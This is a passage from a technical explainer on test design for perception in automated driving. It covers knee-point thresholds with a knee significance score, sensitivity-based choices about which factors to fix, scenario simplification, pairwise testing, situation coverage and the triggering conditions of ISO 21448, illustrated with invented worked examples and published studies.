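On the fine grid, Cañas and Kerekes looked for the value of each factor at which detection begins to drop sharply. They varied one factor at a time, plotted the wAUC against it and located the bend in the curve with the Kneedle algorithm. Kneedle scales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and picks the point furthest from that line.

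An invented curve shows how this works:

| Visibility | wAUC | Scaled visibility x | Scaled wAUC y | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 km | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 4 km | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 6 km | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 8 km | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 10 km | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 12 km | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 14 km | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
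| 16 km | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 18 km | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap y − x is proportional to the distance from the line, so the knee is at 6 km. Below 6 km, each lost kilometre of visibility degrades perception much more than it does above.

Almost any curve has a point furthest from the line, even if the bend is too slight to matter. Cañas and Kerekes therefore give each knee a *knee significance score*:

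KSS = (wAUC at the knee − lowest wAUC) × (area between scaled curve and line) / ½

The first part measures how much performance there is to lose below the knee, and the second measures how sharply the curve bends. The invented curve scores 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.37. The paper compares two other curves. One bends more sharply, with an area of 0.37 against 0.26, but loses only 0.16 below its knee, while the other loses 0.45. The curve with the larger loss scores higher, 0.23 against 0.12.

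Before extracting the curves, Cañas and Kerekes interpolated the results for the seven targets to ten evenly spaced contrasts, because most of the seven had low contrast. This gave 4,000 curves for each of the other three factors. They discarded knees with a score below 0.02. The rest gave these thresholds:

| Factor | All knees | Most significant knees | Highest KSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 2–12 km | 2–6 km | 0.7 |
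| Target's share of the pixel | 15–75% | 15–35% | 0.55 |
| Tail parameter | 3–8 | 3–5 | 0.3 |

They conclude that visibility is the main limiting factor when it is between 2 and 6 km. Above about 6 km, the target's share of the pixel becomes the main factor. Background clutter has its greatest effect when the air is clear and the target fills more than half the pixel.

### How far to trust a knee

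A knee's position depends on the range of the factor. If the invented curve stopped at 10 km, its knee would be at 4 km. If it continued to 50 km with the wAUC still at 0.80, the knee would be at 10 km. The detector would be the same in all three cases. The reported thresholds are therefore specific to the fine grid, and Cañas and Kerekes caution that the values may not apply to other systems and environments.

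The algorithm also rarely finds a knee near the ends of the range, because the gap is always zero at both ends and usually small near them. Cañas and Kerekes found no knees at a target share of 85% and take this to mean that large shares seldom limit detection. That is plausible, but a knee there would be unlikely in any case, because on a scale from 5 to 95%, the gap at 85% can't exceed 0.11 for a curve that rises above the line.

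A knee also does not show whether performance is acceptable. If a mission needed a wAUC of 0.75, the invented detector would require visibility of nearly 10 km, although its knee is at 6 km. Because the score multiplies the loss by the bend, a factor that lowers the wAUC from 0.9 to 0.1 in a straight line scores zero, so a tester who ranked factors by this score could discard the most harmful one. The score is better suited to describing a bend in performance as a factor changes, once other evidence has shown that the factor is important.

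The interpolation changed the mix of targets too. In the forest, four of the seven original targets had a contrast of 61.2 or less, but only two of the ten evenly spaced values are that low. So the thresholds mostly describe targets that stand out from their background, and a team looking for grey felt under trees might need better conditions. Interpolating also assumes that haze affects two targets with the same contrast in the same way, even if one is red and the other green.

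The scores rank visibility first, the target's share second and the tail parameter third, the same order as in the correlation ranking. Cañas and Kerekes regard this agreement as "independent support" for the score, but both results come from the same model and output measure, and largely from the same conditions. Three factors also have only six possible orders, so random scores would match one time in six.

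The study draws on a dissertation, *End-to-End Systems Limitations in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (Canas, 2025), which includes lattice targets for validation. Researchers can build these targets to fill a known share of each pixel and fly a sensor over them on a drone. This is a good way to check the predicted effect of target share, but a much weaker check on visibility, because a sensor on a drone views the target through far less haze than one on an aircraft at 10 km.

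### Wider ranges against finer steps

Cañas and Kerekes saved a great deal of computing by fixing three factors. If they had given all six factors other than contrast ten values each, they would have needed seven million runs per type of scene, or about 219 days at 2.7 seconds a run. Their fine grid took a little over five hours per type, assuming the runs were done one after another. Vassilev and colleagues made no comparable saving, because their second set was slightly larger than their first and still varied the weather and the objects together.

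Once a factor is fixed, later runs can't show that fixing it was a mistake. Cañas and Kerekes set the relative signal error to zero, its most favourable value, and never varied it again. A sensor with a 10% error might reach its knee at a higher visibility, or lose so much performance that the knee hardly matters. The coarse grid contains some evidence on this because it combines each level of error with each level of visibility, but the correlations average over those combinations.

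Cañas and Kerekes describe the fine grid as a narrower range, but they narrowed only visibility, from 2–50 km to 1–18 km, and slightly widened the ranges of target share and the tail parameter. Cutting visibility at 18 km made sense because detection improved little beyond that point, and it put more points where detection changes quickly. But someone who had screened only clear days, from 18 to 50 km, would probably have found a much lower correlation for visibility and might have dropped it.

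Vassilev and colleagues widened their ranges and found failures that the screening set could not have shown, such as the one with an altered sign on a clear day. Finding these failures helps to define the operational design domain, but the original ranking might no longer hold over the wider ranges. They could have ranked the factors again over those ranges, this time with the sun straight ahead. Instead they described individual runs, which can prove that a combination of factors can lead to failure but can't show which factor was responsible.

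Combining the two approaches would be difficult because Kneedle needs a reasonably fine grid, and the screening set has only three fog densities, so the knee could only be at the middle one. The stop-sign networks are also less predictable than the hyperspectral model, whose smooth statistical distributions tend to produce smooth curves. As the car approached the altered sign on a clear day, mean confidence fell, rose, fell and rose again. A single knee would describe that curve badly, and a tester would learn more by recording how often and at what distances the confidence drops below the limit.

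## Turning a ranking into a test plan

Suppose a tester wants to try eight values of each of five factors. Testing every combination takes 8⁵ = 32,768 runs. If screening shows that only three factors matter, the tester can fix the other two and needs 8³ = 512 runs. At 50 images a run, that is 25,600 images instead of about 1.6 million. But the 512 runs cover only one sixty-fourth of the full grid, and the tester relies on the ranking for the rest.

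For the invented detector, the one-at-a-time screen ranked dirt first, with fog and darkness tied for second. A tester who can vary only two factors might choose dirt and darkness and fix fog at "clear". The highest miss rate in these tests is 0.16, because the plan leaves out every condition with a miss rate above 0.5. Adding images doesn't help, because none of them contains fog.

### Which factors to vary

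Song, Engström and Runeson (2023), in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden and found that the companies still selected test scenarios largely by hand. One interviewee, a specialist at a vehicle manufacturer, asked for more research on how to select parameters systematically, so that automated searches for failures can work well. This is one person's opinion from 2022, but a screen could meet that need.

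The decision to fix a factor should rest on its total effect, which means the total-order index or, in a Morris study, μ*. For independent factors, the total-order index even gives the price of fixing. If the tester fixes factor i at a value drawn at random from its distribution, the average squared error in the output is

E[(Y − Y_fixed)²] = 2·T_i·Var(Y)

For fog at equal odds, this is 2 × 0.62 × 0.0828 = 0.103. The square root gives a typical error of 0.32 in the miss rate, compared with only 0.07 for dirt.

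A tester can make a small average error and still miss rare failures. If fog is present 1% of the time and darkness 30%, a tester who always assumes clear air makes a typical error of only 0.035 but misses every failure. At those same frequencies, fog's total-order index for failure is 0.99. If the plan is meant to find failures, the tester should use that index to decide whether to vary fog.

The sensitivity estimates also have to be accurate enough to justify dropping a factor. In *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation*, Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues (2023) simulated a car braking in an emergency as a cyclist crosses its path. They varied seven factors in 4,000 runs, ranked them with the PAWN index and added a dummy factor for comparison. The bicycle's length and width and both coordinates of an obstacle beside the road scored below the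 dummy. Coppola and colleagues call these four factors only potentially uninfluential, because such low scores may come from a real effect or from estimation error. In samples of about 500 runs, the slope of the road was indistinguishable from these four. Its influence became clear only in larger samples, so a tester who had stopped early might have held it constant.

It makes sense to fix a factor only when even the upper end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity is too small to matter. Wrongly dropping a factor hides failures, which is worse than the extra test runs needed to keep one that has little effect.

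### At what value to fix the others

The cyclist scenario comes from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, whose protocol fixes the bicycle's speed at 15 km/h. Coppola and colleagues compared a matrix of tests based on that protocol with their own runs:

| | Fixed matrix | Seven factors varied |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 54 | 4,000 |
| Car speed | 20–60 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| Bicycle speed | 15 km/h | 10–40 km/h |
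| Road slope | −1, 0 or 1° | −3.45 to 3.45° |
| Failed runs | 10 (19%) | 1,213 (30%) |
| Worst stopping point | 2.71 m too far | 6.84 m too far |

Bicycle speed was the most influential factor overall, with a median index of 0.365 against 0.320 for the car's speed. Above about 30 km/h, twice the fixed value, failures outnumbered successes.

Another reason to vary the bicycle's speed is that it affects whether the radar can see the cyclist. If both vehicles hold their speed on a collision course, the cyclist stays at the same angle from the car's direction of travel, arctan(bicycle speed / car speed). At 15 km/h that angle never exceeds 37 degrees, which is inside the simulated radar's view of 50 degrees to each side. At 40 km/h the cyclist is outside the view whenever the car drives slower than about 34 km/h, a situation the fixed matrix never tests.

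The simulated radar was ideal, so the study doesn't cover the errors of a perception network. Bicycle speed also ranked as high as it did partly because its range was wide, and when Coppola and colleagues ranked the factors for failed runs only, the car's speed came first. The comparison does show that fixing a factor at an official-looking value can hide the worst results.

If a factor has to stay fixed, a tester looking for failures can fix it at its worst value instead of a typical one. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described testing a sensor's detection range this way: find the worst case, then assume that milder conditions are safe. This works only if performance keeps getting worse as the factor moves in one direction, so it doesn't work for exposure time, which can be too short or too long.

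Coppola and colleagues kept light constant because it has no effect on a radar, which is a good reason. If the manufacturer later adds a camera, that reason no longer applies, and the tester has to remember that there was no other reason to keep light constant.

### Factors that the scenario leaves out

Testers also fix factors without noticing when they describe a scenario. For example, specifying that a simulated car changes lanes at constant speed fixes its acceleration at zero.

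De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured the effect of such simplifications. They started from the scenarios in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, and took matching events from drone recordings of German motorways: 362 cars cutting in, 819 cutting out and 482 braking hard. They simulated each event with ten different starting gaps and four models of a careful driver, first with the recorded movements and then with simplified ones. Two numbers summarise how well the results agree:

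- *Recall* is the share of failures in the recorded version that also occur in the simplified one.
- *Precision* is the share of failures in the simplified version that also occur in the recorded one.

For cars that brake, the description modelled on the regulation uses a starting speed, a final speed and a mean deceleration. It missed many failures for most combinations of driver model and failure criterion. A description with five parameters derived from the recorded speed curves gave the best results. For cars that cut in, treating the lane change as instantaneous usually created false failures, because the driver model had less time to react. Adding the other car's acceleration to the description helped, but the best description depended on the driver model and the failure criterion.

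Good agreement can also be meaningless. For example, one driver model came within a second of a collision in 4,819 of the 4,820 braking runs, and every description scored perfectly on that model's runs.

Recall and precision can also be used to check a decision to fix a factor. If a miss rate above 0.5 counts as a failure of the invented detector, fixing fog at "clear" gives a recall of 0. Fixing it at "present" gives a recall of 1, but precision is only 0.5 if fog is present half the time and 0.01 if it is present 1% of the time. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that recall alone may be enough for safety, although the assessment is then conservative, with a potentially safe system producing failures.

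They also recommend replaying some recorded scenarios without simplification. That applies to perception too, because a test with uniform fog along the whole approach can't show the effect of a thick patch just before the stop sign.

More parameters are not always better, because each one makes it harder to cover the space and to estimate how often its values occur.

### Ranges and levels

For the factors that do vary, the operational design domain gives a starting range. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical list of operating conditions and for the format in which a manufacturer defines the domain. It also has clauses on monitoring those conditions and on the consequences for scenario-based testing. The standard applies mainly to systems that do all the driving under limited conditions. A list like this helps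 the tester avoid forgetting a factor, but a screen is still needed to rank the factors.

Tests should go somewhat beyond the domain's limit, since the weather can exceed it and a failure just outside may leave very little margin. One of Song's interviewees creates critical scenarios by drawing the boundaries of the domain and testing along them. Widening a factor's range also makes sense when failures cluster at the end of it. Narrowing a range is riskier, and should be done only if the output is flat, and far from its limit, at all settings of the other factors. For example, a flat curve for thin fog by day doesn't justify skipping thin fog at night.

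The old ranking is out of date whenever a factor's range changes. The tester can recalculate the ranking from the existing runs if the new range lies inside the old one, but needs new runs if the range is wider.

Not every factor needs eight levels. Eight fog densities, four sun heights and a wet or dry road make 64 combinations. Extra levels are most useful where the output changes quickly, such as at bicycle speeds around 30 km/h in the study by Coppola and colleagues.

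Repeatedly halving the interval that contains an abrupt change locates it with fewer tests than refining the whole grid. Suppose the miss rate jumps at a fog density of 73%. Eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 100% place the jump between 71.4 and 85.7%. Halving that interval three times, each time keeping the half that contains the jump, narrows it from 14.3 percentage points to 1.8. An even grid that fine would need 57 levels. Halving is reliable only if there is a single jump and the miss rates are measured well enough to tell the two sides apart.

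### Which combinations to run

*Combinatorial testing*, or t-way testing, is a compromise between changing factors one at a time and testing every combination of all their values. The tester chooses a number t and a set of runs in which every combination of values of any t factors occurs at least once. With t = 2, this is called pairwise testing.

For the invented detector, pairwise testing takes four runs, the same number as the one-at-a-time screen. The earlier half fraction is one such set of runs, and its only failed run has all three bad conditions. Every pairwise set includes a run on a foggy night, so the tester will see a miss rate of 0.70 or 0.80.

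To find out which factors are responsible, the tester can repeat the failed run with one factor removed at a time. Removing dirt leaves the miss rate at 0.70, but removing only fog or only darkness lowers it to 0.16. At least when the lens is dirty, the failure occurs only with both fog and darkness.

The difficulty is choosing t. Coppola and colleagues point out that t should come from empirical evidence, which new systems lack. A screen provides some. If single factors and pairs explain nearly all the variation in whether the system fails, t = 2 is defensible. The choice also depends on the limit for failure. With a limit of 0.75, the system fails on a foggy night only if the lens is also dirty, and a pairwise set might miss this failure by including a foggy night only with a clean lens.

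A pairwise design for five factors at eight levels each takes 64 runs. A failure that requires one particular value of each of three factors has a one in eight chance of appearing in those runs. A design that covers every three-way combination of values (t = 3) takes 512 runs.

This is also the number of runs in the full grid of three factors. Because 8 is a power of a prime number, mathematicians can construct a set of 512 runs in which every combination of values of *any* three of the five factors occurs exactly once. The set contains the complete grid of the three leading factors and also varies the two factors that the tester would have fixed. In a simulator, this requires no extra runs. The map of the leading factors becomes noisier if the other two do have an effect, but the tester needs to know whether they do.

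### Checking the factors that were dropped

Changing a factor on a test track takes time, so the tester may still prefer to fix some factors for most of the runs. The remaining runs should then form a *check sample*, in which every factor varies at random, including those fixed in the main runs. The tester compares the results with predictions based on the main runs.

A check sample should spread its values evenly over each factor's range. If fog and darkness each appear independently in half of the check runs, ten runs have a 94% chance of including a foggy night. If the sample instead follows the weather, and only 0.3% of conditions are foggy nights, the tester needs about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of including one.

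After 60 runs without a surprise, the tester can be 95% confident that surprises occupy less than about 5% of the space sampled, but a small region of failures could easily remain.

### Situation coverage for a degraded camera

*Situation coverage* divides the conditions into a grid of situations and records which ones the tests have included. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such grids to write safety requirements for degraded cameras.

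They begin with an existing list of 30 noise factors and remove those that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames. Their table has 22 factors in five groups, with two or three states each, such as no, low or high lens scratching. It also records which factors tend to occur together. The next step is to combine the states within each group:

| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
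| Differences between individual cameras | Misalignment | 72 |
| Change over time | Degraded lens | 36 |
| Usage | Lens scratch | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Windscreen distortion | 24 |

Each row of the resulting coverage tables becomes part of a requirement. For example, a pedestrian detector has to locate people at a crossing 50 m ahead under all the conditions in those rows.

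The proposal is a position paper without test results. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they use expert input only to illustrate the process, so the states and dependencies do not come from a real consultation. They leave it to future work to decide which situations are most critical.

The five grids have 252 rows in total, but combining them into one would give about 81 million. Keeping them separate means that no test covers a scratched lens in low light, because those factors are in different groups. A screen across all 22 factors could show which groups interact and have to share a grid. With 10 Morris trajectories, the screen would take 230 runs.

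Their definition of a state causes another problem. They suggest calling a scratch "high" if it impairs object detection. The tester then can't assign the state before testing, and the state may change whenever somebody retrains the network. Measuring the scratch in millimetres would avoid this.

### When to hand over to a search

Grids become inefficient when failures fill only a small part of the space. An *adaptive search*, which uses the results so far to choose the next run, then finds more failures than a grid does.

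Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, tested a simple emergency brake in the CARLA simulator, using a scenario in which a car follows another that brakes suddenly. They varied the following car's speed and the gap at which it starts to brake. Their optimiser begins with random runs, fits a surrogate model to the results, and then picks each new run to balance getting close to a predicted failure with exploring areas that have no runs. It found 11 violations of the required safe distance in 70 runs, compared with two in an evenly spread sample of the same size.

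This is a single comparison on an easy problem, and the failures occurred at high speeds and short gaps, as expected. More interestingly, the same speed and gap could give different results, because more than 25 other factors, including the weather, the vehicle model and the starting position, varied but were not given to the optimiser. Factors such as the shape of the road caused most of these differences. Specifying every factor would remove this apparent randomness but might exclude important failures. Screening the hidden factors first would show which ones to include in the search.

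Molin and colleagues recommend a guided search when each run needs a lot of computation or failures occupy a small region. Evenly spread sampling suits simulations that need little computation, since the runs are independent and can go in parallel, and it gives a better overview. A tester can reasonably switch from even sampling to guided search once the ranking has stabilised and further grid runs only confirm failures they can already explain.

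A search needs limits, or it will find failures that matter little. Two people interviewed by Song and colleagues warned of unrealistic or extremely improbable scenarios. Another said that without a good sensor simulation, the search only finds problems in the software that comes after perception. Such a search would miss the failures a perception test is meant to find.

Molin and colleagues attach a condition to each test, such as a maximum deceleration for the car ahead, and excuse the system if that car breaks the condition. But the system is still at fault if it violates the safe distance before the other car brakes too hard. The same should hold for fog. If the system misses a sign in permitted fog, it has failed, even if the fog later thickens beyond the operational design domain.

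### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A tester needs the range of each input factor to find failures, but also needs to know how common each combination of conditions is to estimate how often those failures happen on the road. For example, the invented detector fails in a quarter of conditions when the test spreads them evenly, but in only 0.3% when fog is rare.

In the cyclist study, 30% of runs failed when all bicycle speeds between 10 and 40 km/h were equally likely. A different upper limit would change that share, so it is likewise not the chance of hitting a cyclist. The worst stopping point is easier to interpret because it shows what can happen somewhere within the ranges.

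Importance sampling tests failure-prone conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weights the results to estimate the real failure rate. Coppola and colleagues cite a study in which it needed 300 to 100,000 times fewer runs than plain random sampling. They add that it works only with few factors and some knowledge of their distributions. Screening can reduce the number of factors, but testers still need to know how those factors are distributed, including how often fog and darkness occur together.

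Conditions shouldn't be left out of the plan just because they are rare. One of Song's interviewees argued for testing situations that nobody has yet seen in traffic, because vehicles and roads keep changing.

### Triggering conditions in the standards

The main standard for this kind of failure is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example because a camera performs poorly in glare. ISO lists it as due for revision.

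A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction which may lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO (2022) has a clause on identifying and evaluating such conditions, including those related to sensors, and on judging whether the system's response to them is acceptable. Later clauses cover known scenarios, unknown scenarios and monitoring after release. Its example test methods include deliberately injecting potential triggering conditions. The standard also mentions the optical properties of the windscreen and vibration from a sensor's mounting, which a tester could include as factors.

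A ranking lists factors, such as fog density, but a test plan needs triggering conditions, such as "fog above 73% at night". To find them, the tester has to map where the failures occur and then check how they affect the vehicle. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of glare that makes a camera miss the car ahead in one frame. Software that tracks objects over time will very likely correct this. If it doesn't, harm still requires a dangerous situation, such as a short gap at motorway speed. A factor that ranks first for misses in single images may therefore matter less for the complete vehicle.

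The tester also has to repeat the screen when the system changes. In the TaxiNet study by Fremont and colleagues, time of day lost most of its importance after retraining. If only the network is new, the tester can run it on the stored images from the first screen, which takes little work, provided that the network's outputs didn't steer the vehicle during image collection. A new sensor requires new images. Some of Song and colleagues' interviewees expect to collect their driving data again after a change of sensors, and the tester may also have to reconsider every earlier decision to hold a factor constant.
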